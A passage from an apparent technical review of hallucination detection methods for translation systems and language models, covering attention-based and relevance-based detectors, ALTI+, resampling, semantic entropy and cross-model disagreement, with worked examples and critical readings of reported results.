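When the researchers marked in advance where each passage began and ended, a detector trained on answers had an AUROC of 0.853 on summaries, and one trained on summaries had an AUROC of 0.820 on answers. These boundaries are unknown in live use, so the researchers also tested the detectors on windows of eight tokens. The AUROC was then 0.87 and 0.85 when the detectors were trained and tested on the same task, but only 0.66 across tasks in either direction. A classifier that used the model's hidden states did better within a task but worse across tasks,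 where its AUROC was about 0.58.

In the learned weights, a high ratio pointed to faithful text for some heads and to hallucination for others, so more attention to the document does not always mean fewer hallucinations. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the second group of heads keeps the text consistent with itself, but they did not test this. Detectors limited to either group did worse than detectors using the same number of heads from both.

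The detector can also guide text generation. Having Llama 2 7B generate eight continuations at a time and keeping the one with the best detector score raised the share of correct summaries on a new dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%.

Sun and colleagues designed their detector for cases where the model attends to the right passage but does not use it. For each selected attention head, they take the 10% of document tokens with the most attention and compare their hidden states in the last layer with that of the token being written. Low similarity suggests that what the head attended to had little effect on the output. A second score measures how much each feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction of the next word. These layers process each token separately and seem to store much of what a model has learned in training. The detector adds up the second score over some of the later layers and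 subtracts the similarity score, with weights fitted to labelled data.

On RAGTruth, a set of responses that people had checked against the supplied documents, a version that works on longer chunks of text had AUROCs of 0.746 for Llama 2 7B, 0.824 for Llama 2 13B and 0.729 for Llama 3 8B. It beat the best competing method for each model by less than 0.02 on RAGTruth and by 0.03 to 0.12 on a second dataset. This version uses a separate embedding model to compare chunks, so it does not rely only on the language model's internal signals.

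Other detectors use the overall pattern of attention. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) measures how far each head's attention is from being evenly spread, much like the simplest optimal-transport detector, but keeps a separate value for each head. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) treats the attention weights as links in a network and trains a classifier on numbers that can indicate bottlenecks in that network.

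The attention patterns that accompany hallucinations are less clear in large language models than in translation. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) associates hallucinations with tokens that attend too much to themselves and only diffusely to earlier tokens, especially in the last layer. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) associates them with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a disproportionate share of the attention. Both could be true if a sink takes most of the attention and the rest is spread thinly. Binkowski and colleagues also show mathematically that earlier attention-based detectors depend on sinks without being designed to. Their own classifier relies mainly on sinks with large value vectors, which can affect the output.

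### Using a detector on another model

A detector with one weight per head can't be used directly on another model. To use their detector on Llama 2 13B, which has 1,600 heads, Chuang and colleagues ran that model and the smaller one on the same text and fitted a regression that estimates the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. On marked passages from a different task, the transferred detector had an AUROC of 0.735 for summaries and 0.782 for answers. A detector trained directly on the larger model had 0.840 and 0.843.

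Those two models belong to the same family. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 2 7B with Mistral 7B, both of which have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the lookback ratios of heads in the same position were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.04). They then trained detectors on five of six models and tested them on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. Lookback Lens had an average AUROC of 0.515, close to guessing. Matching similar heads across models first raised it to 0.571, still below the 0.598 of plain token probabilities.

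LEMON, their own detector, reached an AUROC of 0.694, or 0.656 without token probabilities as an input. It is a neural network whose output doesn't change when the heads within a layer are shuffled, so it has to learn patterns that don't depend on a head's position. On ten other models answering questions from memory, it averaged 0.677, against 0.538 for token probabilities alone. LEMON therefore transfers much better than the alternatives, though an AUROC below 0.7 would still mean many false alarms.

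Reading out the attention takes some extra computation, because fast implementations never store the full table of attention weights. LEMON added about 6% to the time Llama 2 13B needed per token. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reduces the extra work by computing only the summary figures a detector needs, such as the total attention on the prompt. It also describes how to check models whose weights and attention are not public, by running the document and the finished answer through a small separate model and using that model's attention. This avoids the transfer problem, since the detector always works with the same model, but the attention is not that of the model that wrote the answer.

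## How much each source word contributes to the output

A source word with a large attention weight may still contribute little, because the vector multiplied by that weight can be close to zero. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) measures the length of the weighted vector instead.

The two measures can differ greatly. Dale and colleagues found that most heads in NLLB-200, the multilingual model that produced the HalOmi translations, put about 75% of their attention on the end-of-sentence token. That token's encoder vector was roughly a tenth the size of the others. Suppose the token has a weight of 0.75 and a vector length of 0.1, while "Fenster" has a weight of 0.25 and a vector length of 1. The products are 0.075 and 0.25, so "Fenster" contributes over three times as much despite receiving a third of the attention.

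The optimal-transport detector had an average AUROC of only 0.53 on HalOmi, although it had done well on the German-English set. Dale and colleagues suspected that the end-of-sentence token was the cause, but leaving it out did not improve the score.

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) supports the idea that the decoder uses this token to skip the source. In the paper's German-English system, the more attention the token received, the more of the decoder's vector came from the words already written. Attention weights had an error rate of 47.7%, and estimated contributions 38.8%, when compared with 508 sentence pairs in which people had matched each word to its translation.

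Attention weights also cannot show how much the source matters compared with the target prefix, which is the output the decoder has already produced. The weights on the source add up to one at every step, even if the decoder relies almost entirely on the prefix.

### Relevance propagation

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured both with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from computer vision. It starts from the score of the token that the model rates highest and divides that score among the neurons in the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it, and so on down to the input tokens. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the neuron $i$ below it receives

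$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}^{+}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the amount that neuron $i$ added to the input of neuron $j$, and the plus sign means negative amounts count as zero. (The full rule also has a constant term.) Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and three neurons below it added 3, 1 and −2 to its input. The first receives 0.45, the second 0.15 and the third nothing, so the total is still 0.6. Voita and colleagues approximate attention layers with a linear function because these layers are not simple sums.

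At each decoder layer, some of the relevance passes to the encoder and from there to the source tokens. The rest ends up on the target prefix. If the total is set to 1, then at every step $t$

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

At the first step the source has the whole share, because there is no prefix yet.

Voita and colleagues applied the method to English-French systems, averaging the results across 1,000 sentence pairs. The source's share fell as the translation got longer. It dropped sharply when they gave the system the start of an unrelated French sentence as its prefix, even if the prefix was a single token. Systems trained on more data relied more on the source, while systems with exposure bias relied more on the prefix. These results fit the medical system that continued "Do not drive or use" with "machines". But the researchers supplied the unrelated prefixes themselves,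 so that experiment did not show what happens when a system starts to hallucinate on its own.

### Three hypotheses

Xu and colleagues examined hallucinations that a system had written itself. They call their approach model introspection and used relevance propagation to test three hypotheses:

- Low source contribution: the system relies too much on the prefix and too little on the source. This was the hypothesis of Voita and colleagues.
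- Local source contribution: the system relies on only a few of the source tokens. This idea comes from *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, the 2018 paper usually cited as Lee et al., and rested on attention patterns in an older type of network.
- Static source contribution: the system keeps relying on the same source tokens from one step to the next.

To get enough examples, Xu and colleagues took 50,000 sentence pairs from the training data of their English-Chinese system and altered the English in one of three ways. They deleted random characters to create misspellings, capitalised the first letters of random words, or inserted a token at the start. Much as in earlier perturbation tests, they counted a translation as a hallucination if the alteration had changed it almost completely, but they excluded copies of the English. This gave 623 hallucinations from misspelling, 270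 from capitalisation and 1,307 from insertion, each paired with the translation of the unaltered sentence.

One of the original sentences says that Republicans Abroad are not running a similar election. When a few letters were missing from it, the Chinese translation said that "big ear comments" administrators may keep or delete any content in the comments they manage.

The source's share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations than in the original translations, which contradicts the hypothesis that the source contributes little to hallucinations. The end-of-sentence token accounted for a similar proportion of the source contribution in both, 10.8% in the hallucinations and 11.2% in the originals.

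For the local hypothesis, Xu and colleagues measured the share of source tokens with a contribution above a threshold. This share was lower in hallucinations, so most of the contribution came from fewer words. These words tended to be near the start of the source sentence, even when the misspellings and capitals were spread throughout it. In the original translations, the end of the sentence contributed more.

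They tested the static hypothesis with a new measure, staticity. At each step, the contributions of the source tokens form a vector. Staticity divides the output into segments of $k$ tokens, averages the vectors within each segment, and compares each average $\bar{R}_m$ with the next:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M-1} \frac{\bar{R}_m \cdot \bar{R}_{m+1}}{\|\bar{R}_m\|\,\|\bar{R}_{m+1}\|}$$

where $M$ is the number of segments. Each term is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have no source token in common.

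For example, a source might have three words and each segment one token. If the contributions are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) at one step and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at the next, the products add up to 0.49 and the vectors' lengths are 0.735 and 0.678. The staticity is therefore 0.98, which is high because the decoder still uses mainly the first word. If the second vector is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) instead, the products add up to 0.18 and both lengths are 0.735, so the staticity drops to 0.33 because the decoder now uses mainly the third word.

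Longer segments help detect repetition. A decoder that alternates between two source words has a staticity of 0 with segments of one token, but 1 with segments of two, because every segment then has the same average.

The table compares relevance with attention. It gives the difference between hallucinations and original translations in standard deviations.

| Measure | Repetitive hallucinations | Other hallucinations |
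|---|---|---|
| Share of high-contribution tokens, from relevance | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| Share of high-contribution tokens, from attention | −1.03 | +0.51 |
| Staticity, from relevance | +3.16 | +2.16 |
| Staticity, from attention | +1.92 | −1.10 |

Attention shows the expected patterns only in repetitive hallucinations, and in the others it shows the opposite patterns. Staticity computed from relevance is by far the clearest sign of hallucination in both groups. The figures for high-contribution tokens are somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues set each method's threshold where the difference was largest.

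### A detector with under 400 parameters

Xu and colleagues then trained a small neural network on about 1,000 translations, roughly half of them hallucinations they provoked by altering the source. Its inputs are the staticity for several segment lengths and the contributions of the first and last few source tokens. The network has fewer than 400 parameters and needs no human labels for training. To save computation, the researchers truncated sources to 40 tokens and traced relevance through only the ten most recent output tokens.

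They tested it on natural translations that three bilingual annotators had labelled, 408 from English to Chinese (including 111 hallucinations) and 423 from German to English (including 189). These are the translations of talks and EU legislation on which the system's own probability score did no better than guessing.

| Detector | German-English F1 | German-English AUROC | English-Chinese F1 | English-Chinese AUROC |
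|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, all inputs | 0.812 | 0.914 | 0.864 | 0.965 |
| Relevance, staticity only | 0.744 | 0.927 | 0.853 | 0.961 |
| Relevance, without staticity | 0.507 | 0.766 | 0.583 | 0.800 |
| Attention, all inputs | 0.674 | 0.701 | 0.477 | 0.686 |

Staticity accounts for most of the detector's performance. Removing it lowers the AUROC by 0.15 to 0.17, while removing the other inputs hardly changes the score. The detector also works on hallucinations that were not deliberately induced, and on legal text very different from the news used for training.

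The detector's false alarm rate was highest for garbled translations whose phrases could still be matched to the source, followed by incomplete translations. It sometimes missed hallucinations that began with rare or unknown words. For example, a German clause about goods shipped for exhibition became an English one ending "IN which YOU WILL BE EXCLUSIVE". Xu and colleagues think the system was still processing the source in such cases but mistranslated a long stretch of it. If so, contributions would keep moving from word to word, and staticity would look normal.

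Hallucinations made up 27% and 45% of the two test sets, far more than in ordinary use, so Xu and colleagues ran a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen English news sentences from 2021. They checked the 20 translations that the detector rated most suspicious, and nine (45%) were hallucinations. The rate was also 45% for a much larger classifier trained on artificial errors, and 35% for LASER, a model that compares the meaning of sentences across languages.

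Combining detectors worked better. With each detector set to flag 1% of the translations, the relevance detector and LASER both flagged very few of the same ones, but 89% of those were hallucinations. The paper reports that the pair detected nine hallucinations, but nine was probably the number of flags, since eight correct flags out of nine gives 89%. Replacing LASER with the larger classifier gave 12 detections at 83% precision, which fits ten correct flags out of 12. Nobody read the other translations, so recall is unknown.

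### ALTI+

Ferrando and colleagues developed a different way to estimate contributions, called ALTI+. Inside an attention layer, the vector computed for a token is a sum of parts, one from each token it draws on. ALTI+ gives more credit to parts that lie closer to the finished vector. If $y$ is that vector and $T_j$ is the part from token $j$, the contribution of token $j$ is

$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_j\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_k\|_1)}$$

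where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose $y$ is (4, 2) and is the sum of (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The size of $y$ is 6, and the three parts are at distances of 2, 4 and 6 from it. The numerators are 4, 2 and 0, and the contributions are 67%, 33% and 0%. The third part could belong to an end-of-sentence token with most of the attention and almost no vector.

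One of the parts in the decoder's cross-attention carries information from the target prefix, so the method covers both the prefix and the source. Multiplying the contributions across layers then gives each input token's share of the final vector. ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward layers and the last step, in which the model turns its vector into word probabilities. It therefore estimates how much each token contributed to the vector, whereas relevance propagation starts from the score of a particular word.

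Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations by inserting a token for an unknown word into the prefix, and the source's share dropped. Dale and colleagues then tried ALTI+ on natural hallucinations, using the 3,415 German-English translations collected by Guerreiro and colleagues. Their detector sums the contributions of all source tokens at each step and averages these sums over the translation.

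| Detector | AUROC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall, fully detached | AUROC, all | Precision at 90% recall, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | 0.987 | 67.4% | 0.849 | 12.5% |
| Log-probability | 0.935 | 31.0% | 0.830 | 13.9% |

For fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ raises about one false alarm for every two hallucinations it catches, which is about as good as the best external detectors. Log-probability raises more than two false alarms for every hallucination it catches. For all hallucinations together, ALTI+ is no real improvement over log-probability. Dale and colleagues think this is because ALTI+ averages over the output words, so words that do come from the source can hide the hallucinated ones.

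English-Spanish examples in HalOmi show the effect. A correct translation of a sentence about Larry Grayson and Wikipedia had a source share of 0.64. The share was 0.23 when the input was a fragment of a timestamp and the system wrote about a social security bill. But a translation that added "de Representantes" to a mention of the Speaker of the House also had a share of 0.64. Log-probability wrongly flagged a correct translation of the single word "Kemet" because the word is rare, while ALTI+ gave the translation a normal share of 0.69.

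Dale and colleagues also scored individual words in HalOmi. ALTI+ contributions did better than log-probability, and combining the two did better still. Contributions have their own bias, because the last piece of a word depends heavily on the pieces before it and so has a low source share even in a good translation.

Omission detection reverses the calculation, measuring how much the system used each source word rather than how much of each output word comes from the source. This detector was the best of all the detectors at finding omissions in natural translations, with a score of 0.77, but it was poor at finding hallucinations, with a score of 0.58.

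### Do hallucinations use the source less?

Xu and colleagues found that the source contributes slightly more to hallucinations than to normal translations, while Dale and colleagues found that it contributes less. The other studies help narrow down why these findings differ.

| Study | Languages | Method | How the hallucinations arose | Source share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | English-French | Relevance propagation | Researchers supplied an unrelated prefix | Lower |
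| Ferrando and colleagues | German-English | ALTI+ | Researchers inserted a token into the prefix | Lower |
| Xu and colleagues | English-Chinese | Relevance propagation | Researchers altered the source | Slightly higher |
| Dale and colleagues, first study | German-English | ALTI+ | Naturally | Lower, mainly if fully detached |
| Dale and colleagues, HalOmi | 18 directions | ALTI+ | Naturally | Lower on average |

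The choice of method can't be the whole explanation, because both methods show a drop when researchers tamper with the prefix. The models are not an obvious cause either, since Xu et al. and the first study by Dale et al. both used a base-size Transformer, though with different languages and training data.

I think the way the hallucinations arose matters more. An unrelated prefix gives the decoder something fluent to continue without the source. Misspelling the source does not change the prefix at first, and the decoder may still draw heavily on the source while using only a few of its words. A hallucination could then have a high source share. Xu and colleagues also cut the outputs off after 15 tokens in this experiment, so they would have missed a drop later in the translation.

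The findings on natural translations also conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues reported the total source share only for provoked hallucinations. Their detector can't use this total, because it rescales the contributions so that the source total is always the same, and cosine similarity ignores vector length. The detector's success on natural text is therefore evidence for static contributions but does not test the low-contribution hypothesis.

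The later HalOmi results support a lower source share in natural hallucinations, but only as a moderate signal. ALTI+ averaged 0.74, against 0.79 for log-probability, on a score that works like AUROC but also measures whether worse hallucinations rank above milder ones. Dale and colleagues then provoked hallucinations by scaling the output of every cross-attention layer down to 30%. ALTI+ rose to 0.83 and log-probability fell to 0.72. The task was easy for ALTI+ because weakening the connection to the source almost automatically lowers the source's share. They warn that results on provoked hallucinations are unlikely to carry over to natural ones, which also applies to the source-altering experiment.

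None of these studies settles whether relevance propagation would also show a lower source share in natural hallucinations. Answering that would require running both relevance propagation and ALTI+ on the same natural translations. Dale and colleagues chose ALTI+ for their first study because relevance propagation takes more computation.

The normal source share also depends on the language. Ferrando and colleagues found a much lower share when a multilingual model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* set its ALTI+ thresholds at the lowest 0.02% of scores on well-resourced languages. It found that the M2M models relied less on the source for languages with little training data, while SMaLL-100 had a high share throughout. A single threshold could therefore flag too many translations in one language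 and too few in another.

### Language models

Another way to measure the influence of the source is to remove it and see how the probabilities change. Suppose the word "machines" has a probability of 0.90 with the source and 0.85 without it. The difference between the logarithms is only 0.06, so the source hardly mattered. If "windows" has a probability of 0.60 with the source and 0.01 without it, the difference is 4.1. In HalOmi, this difference was better than ordinary log-probability at finding hallucinated words in languages with plenty of training data. The method also works for decoder-only models, but it requires a second pass through the model.

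Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Source Context*, used the same idea to reduce hallucinations in Llama 2 7B. They first estimated how much each word contributed to the output when the model translated a Chinese sentence meaning "We just want you to honestly and sincerely say Sorry." The model wrote "Sorry, I'm just an AI and I cannot lie to you." The word "Sorry" contributed heavily to almost everything that followed, while the relevant Chinese words contributed little.

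One of their remedies lowers the score of any token that would be likely without the source, and another increases the attention on part of the source. They tested these and a new training method on 100 sentences, including 64 for which the model had originally produced hallucinations. Each remedy cut the number of hallucinations by a factor of at least 2.5. This suggests that neglect of the source is a cause of such hallucinations as well as a symptom. But the researchers had picked the sentences because their original translations were so unlike the source, and almost any change to the model would have improved some of those translations.

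Example translations in a prompt complicate the measurement because the contributions must be divided among the examples, the source and the prefix. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applied ALTI to Llama 2 7B and to Tower 7B, a version of it adapted for translation, with five example translations in each prompt. In one case, Tower copied the translation from the first example word for word, and the source contributed only about a quarter as much as that example's source text. But the first example usually contributed more than the later ones even in ordinary translations, so a large contribution from an example is not by itself a sign of hallucination. The study left out samples with long contexts because ALTI needed too much GPU memory.

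*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses relevance propagation to check answers based on retrieved documents. The method splits the documents and the answer into short passages. For each passage of the answer, it averages the relevance vectors of the content words and links the passage to the earlier passages with the highest relevance. A small language model, already trained to judge whether two texts agree, then checks whether the linked passages support that passage of the answer. The method flags the whole answer if too many of its passages fail this check.

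On RAGTruth, the new method's reported F1 was 76.6% for answers by Llama 7B and 81.8% for those by Llama 13B. LRP4RAG, an earlier method that uses relevance token by token, scored 73.5% and 75.9%. On a second set of questions, the new method scored 82.2% for Qwen2.5 3B and 89.7% for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 81.7% and 80.8%.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Hu and colleagues label correct answers as the positive class, so their F1 appears to measure how well the detector recognises correct answers. In the Llama 13B data, 590 of 989 answers are correct, and a detector that labelled every answer correct would have an F1 of about 75%. The recall figures for some competing methods are instead consistent with hallucinated answers being the positive class, so the comparison may mix two measures. The small language model also compares the wording of the passages directly, which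 makes it unclear how much of the performance comes from relevance.

Hu and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation, since relevance propagation has to compute gradients inside the model for every token of the answer. *RePPL* (2025) rejects both gradient-based attribution and methods that repeatedly alter the input as too computationally demanding for real-time detection. It instead combines attention maps across layers and heads, which takes less computation but brings back the uncertainty about what an attention weight means.

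## Disagreement between repeated outputs

A translation system that hallucinates may translate the same sentence correctly on another attempt. Beam search normally returns the same text every time, so researchers need a way to vary the output. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers usually turn it off after training, but if they leave it on, each translation comes from a slightly different network.

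Guerreiro and colleagues produced ten such versions, $h_1$ to $h_{10}$, for each original translation $y$ and averaged their similarity to it:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \text{SIM}(h_i, y)$$

For SIM they used METEOR, a score based on the words two texts have in common. A low average suggests a hallucination.

The detector found a good share of the hallucinations in the German-English set, so most of them are unstable. But log-probability had already flagged most of those without extra computation, whereas this method needs ten more translations. METEOR also compares words rather than meanings, so two good translations with different wording can look like a disagreement.

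### Replacing flagged translations

The alternative versions were more useful for repairing translations. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations that log-probability had flagged, generated ten versions of each, and kept the one that COMET-QE rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third of its original level. Almost all the initially correct translations stayed correct. COMET-QE was good at picking the best of the ten versions even though it is a poor detector of hallucinations.

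The system could therefore have translated most of these sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute most hallucinations to "bad luck" during generation. This fits Wang and Sennrich's finding that a hallucination loses most of its probability in the first few words, since a small change to the network could make the right opening more probable than the wrong one. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. Guerreiro and colleagues think these come from near-copies of training sentences, which would be a real defect in the model.

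Dale and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 sentences from the same set, 55% of which had hallucinated translations. They chose among the ten versions of each translation using COMET-QE, LaBSE, or ALTI+, which estimates how much the source sentence contributes to the translation. Each method reduced hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3. ALTI+ did this using only the translation system itself, without a second model, but COMET-QE left fewer errors of other kinds.

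They also compared ways of generating the alternatives and found that beam search with dropout gave better results than random sampling or forms of beam search designed to produce variety. Quality was still rising at ten versions, so generating more could improve it further, though this would take more computation.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Chatbot users can ask the same question several times, even though they cannot switch off units in the network. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, uses this kind of repetition. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the method generates several responses to a prompt and checks whether they support each claim in the main response. A claim they do not support is probably a hallucination. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the underlying assumption is that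 a model's answers are more consistent when it has knowledge of the subject. The double-checking that Kalai and colleagues tried is the simplest version of this idea.

To measure disagreement properly, a detector has to ignore differences in wording. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. A model that always answers "Paris", but splits its probability 40/35/25 between three wordings, has an entropy of 1.08 over those wordings. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compute the entropy over meanings, which they call semantic entropy. Their method has three steps:

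1. Sample ten answers to the question from the same model.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A language model makes this judgment with the question in view, since "Paris" is not a claim on its own. It compares each new answer with one answer from every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
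3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy.

If $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, sets $p_c$ to the fraction of answers in group $c$. It needs only the text of the answers and performed about as well.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times what year a bridge opened. Seven answers give 1932, two give 1934 and one gives 1928, so the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The corresponding values of −p ln p are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to a discrete semantic entropy of 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, if each had a different meaning.

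Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six chat models: Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They used 400 questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), the life sciences (BioASQ), Google searches (NQ-Open) and mathematical word problems (SVAMP). Some datasets come with passages containing the answers, but the researchers left these out because the models made too few mistakes when given them.

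Each detector had to predict whether a separate answer, sampled to favour the most likely tokens, was wrong. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

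Li and colleagues did not find this advantage on the mostly short answers they tested, where perplexity beat every sampling method. But they drew half as many samples and used a different entailment model from some earlier versions, so their test was not an exact replication.

### Repeating the same mistake

When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, the model LLaDA 8B answered "baseball" three times, but the correct answer is football. The semantic entropy of the three answers is zero, the same as if all three had been "football".

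Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation, and *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) likewise argues that measuring uncertainty cannot catch them. How much this matters in practice depends on how common they are.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent only if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They tested semantic entropy separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied between samples, using science questions from SciQ and trivia from TriviaQA. The table gives the AUROCs.

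| Model | SciQ, self-consistent | SciQ, varying | TriviaQA, self-consistent | TriviaQA, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The scores are low largely because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for not varying across repeated outputs. They fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little and so are rated more likely to be wrong than the errors. Token probability did slightly better than semantic entropy in most cases, but its AUROC on self-consistent errors never exceeded 0.63.

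Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The AUROC for all errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by how common each is. If the AUROC were 0.90 for varying errors and 0.45 for self-consistent ones, the overall AUROC would be 0.77 for a model with 30% self-consistent errors and 0.68 for one with 50%. Semantic entropy may therefore work less well on stronger models even if it detects their varying errors just as reliably.

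Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) report shares in *The Detectability Gap*, using a looser definition. They drew three answers to each question and examined the questions where all three were wrong. When they matched answers by shared words, at least two of the three agreed on 59–77% of these questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 62–67% for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the dataset. When they required answers to entail each other, the shares fell to 23–42% and 37–56%, respectively.

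Two matching answers out of three is weak evidence that a model would give the same answer ten times. The study also left out questions that a model got right at least once, where its answers vary most obviously. Some of the repeated "errors" were not false claims. For example, Llama replied three times that it could not determine the religion of St George's Cathedral because several cathedrals have that name. The true share of repeated errors is probably lower than the larger figures suggest, but even the lowest figure, 23%, is too high to ignore.

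Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. When asked to name Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while another model, Dream 7B, gave three different wrong answers. On 181 of the 347 questions that both models got wrong, LLaDA repeated the same answer while Dream's answers varied.

### The cost of sampling and the choice of entailment model

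Semantic entropy requires generating ten extra answers and comparing their meanings. This takes between nine comparisons, if all ten answers mean the same, and 45, if they all differ, and each comparison requires an entailment check in both directions. Using fewer answers saves computation but makes the result less reliable. Darshan and colleagues drew 18 answers from LLaDA for each of 150 questions and classified the answers to each question as repeated or varying. For about 79% of the wrongly answered questions, three answers gave the same classification as all 18. Some researchers avoid sampling by training a classifier to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single pass.

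The result also depends on how the method decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when BSkyB's digital service was launched. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. Because the year does not entail the full date, the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. An even split between the two groups would give an entropy of 0.69, nearly as high as for the bridge with three conflicting dates.

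Researchers have used the name "semantic entropy" for methods that group answers differently. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment between single sentences. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead groups answers whose LaBSE vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.75. That rule might group two sentences that differ in an important date. Darshan and colleagues found that switching from shared words to entailment changed the classification of 15% to 47% of the wrongly answered questions, so two papers can report quite different results for what looks like the same detector.

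### Long answers and questions with several right answers

A biography contains many claims, and a second biography of the same person may cover different ones. Regenerating a single sentence has the same problem, because one version may be about the person's family and the next about their profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a language model split each biography into separate claims and write six questions for each claim that the claim could answer. GPT-4, which had written the biographies, answered each question three more times. The score for a claim is the average semantic entropy over its six questions, with the original claim counted among the answers.

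The test used 21 biographies containing 150 claims, 45 of them false. The method had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, either directly or after showing it the alternative answers. But it required generating 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 in all, not counting the questions and entailment checks. The main source of error was the questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim.

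False claims in long answers also tend to come in runs. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first false claim in each run with those that directly followed it, using answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the 10,900 later claims than for the 2,858 first ones. For example, once a model has written that someone was a baseball player, it may invent a team with little variation between outputs. The comparison covers only false claims, so if semantic entropy also falls for true claims later in an answer, the detector may lose less accuracy than these figures suggest.

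Open or ambiguous questions can have several correct answers. A model asked to name a city in Portugal could give ten different correct answers, which would produce the maximum entropy of 2.30. Semantic entropy therefore works best on questions with a single answer and is likely to raise many false alarms on requests for ideas or recommendations.

### Comparing several models

If a model always repeats the same mistake, another model may still give a different answer. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine both kinds of disagreement. If $r$ and $r'$ are answers from the model being checked, $q$ is an answer from another model, and $s$ measures how similar two answers are in meaning, the two scores are

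$$U_{\text{self}} = 1 - \text{average of } s(r, r') \qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \text{average of } s(r, q)$$

The difference between $U_{\text{total}}$ and $U_{\text{self}}$ is the disagreement that appears only when other models answer. Suppose a model always answers "baseball" and three of four other models name a different sport. If $s$ is 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones, $U_{\text{self}}$ is 0 and $U_{\text{total}}$ is 0.75.

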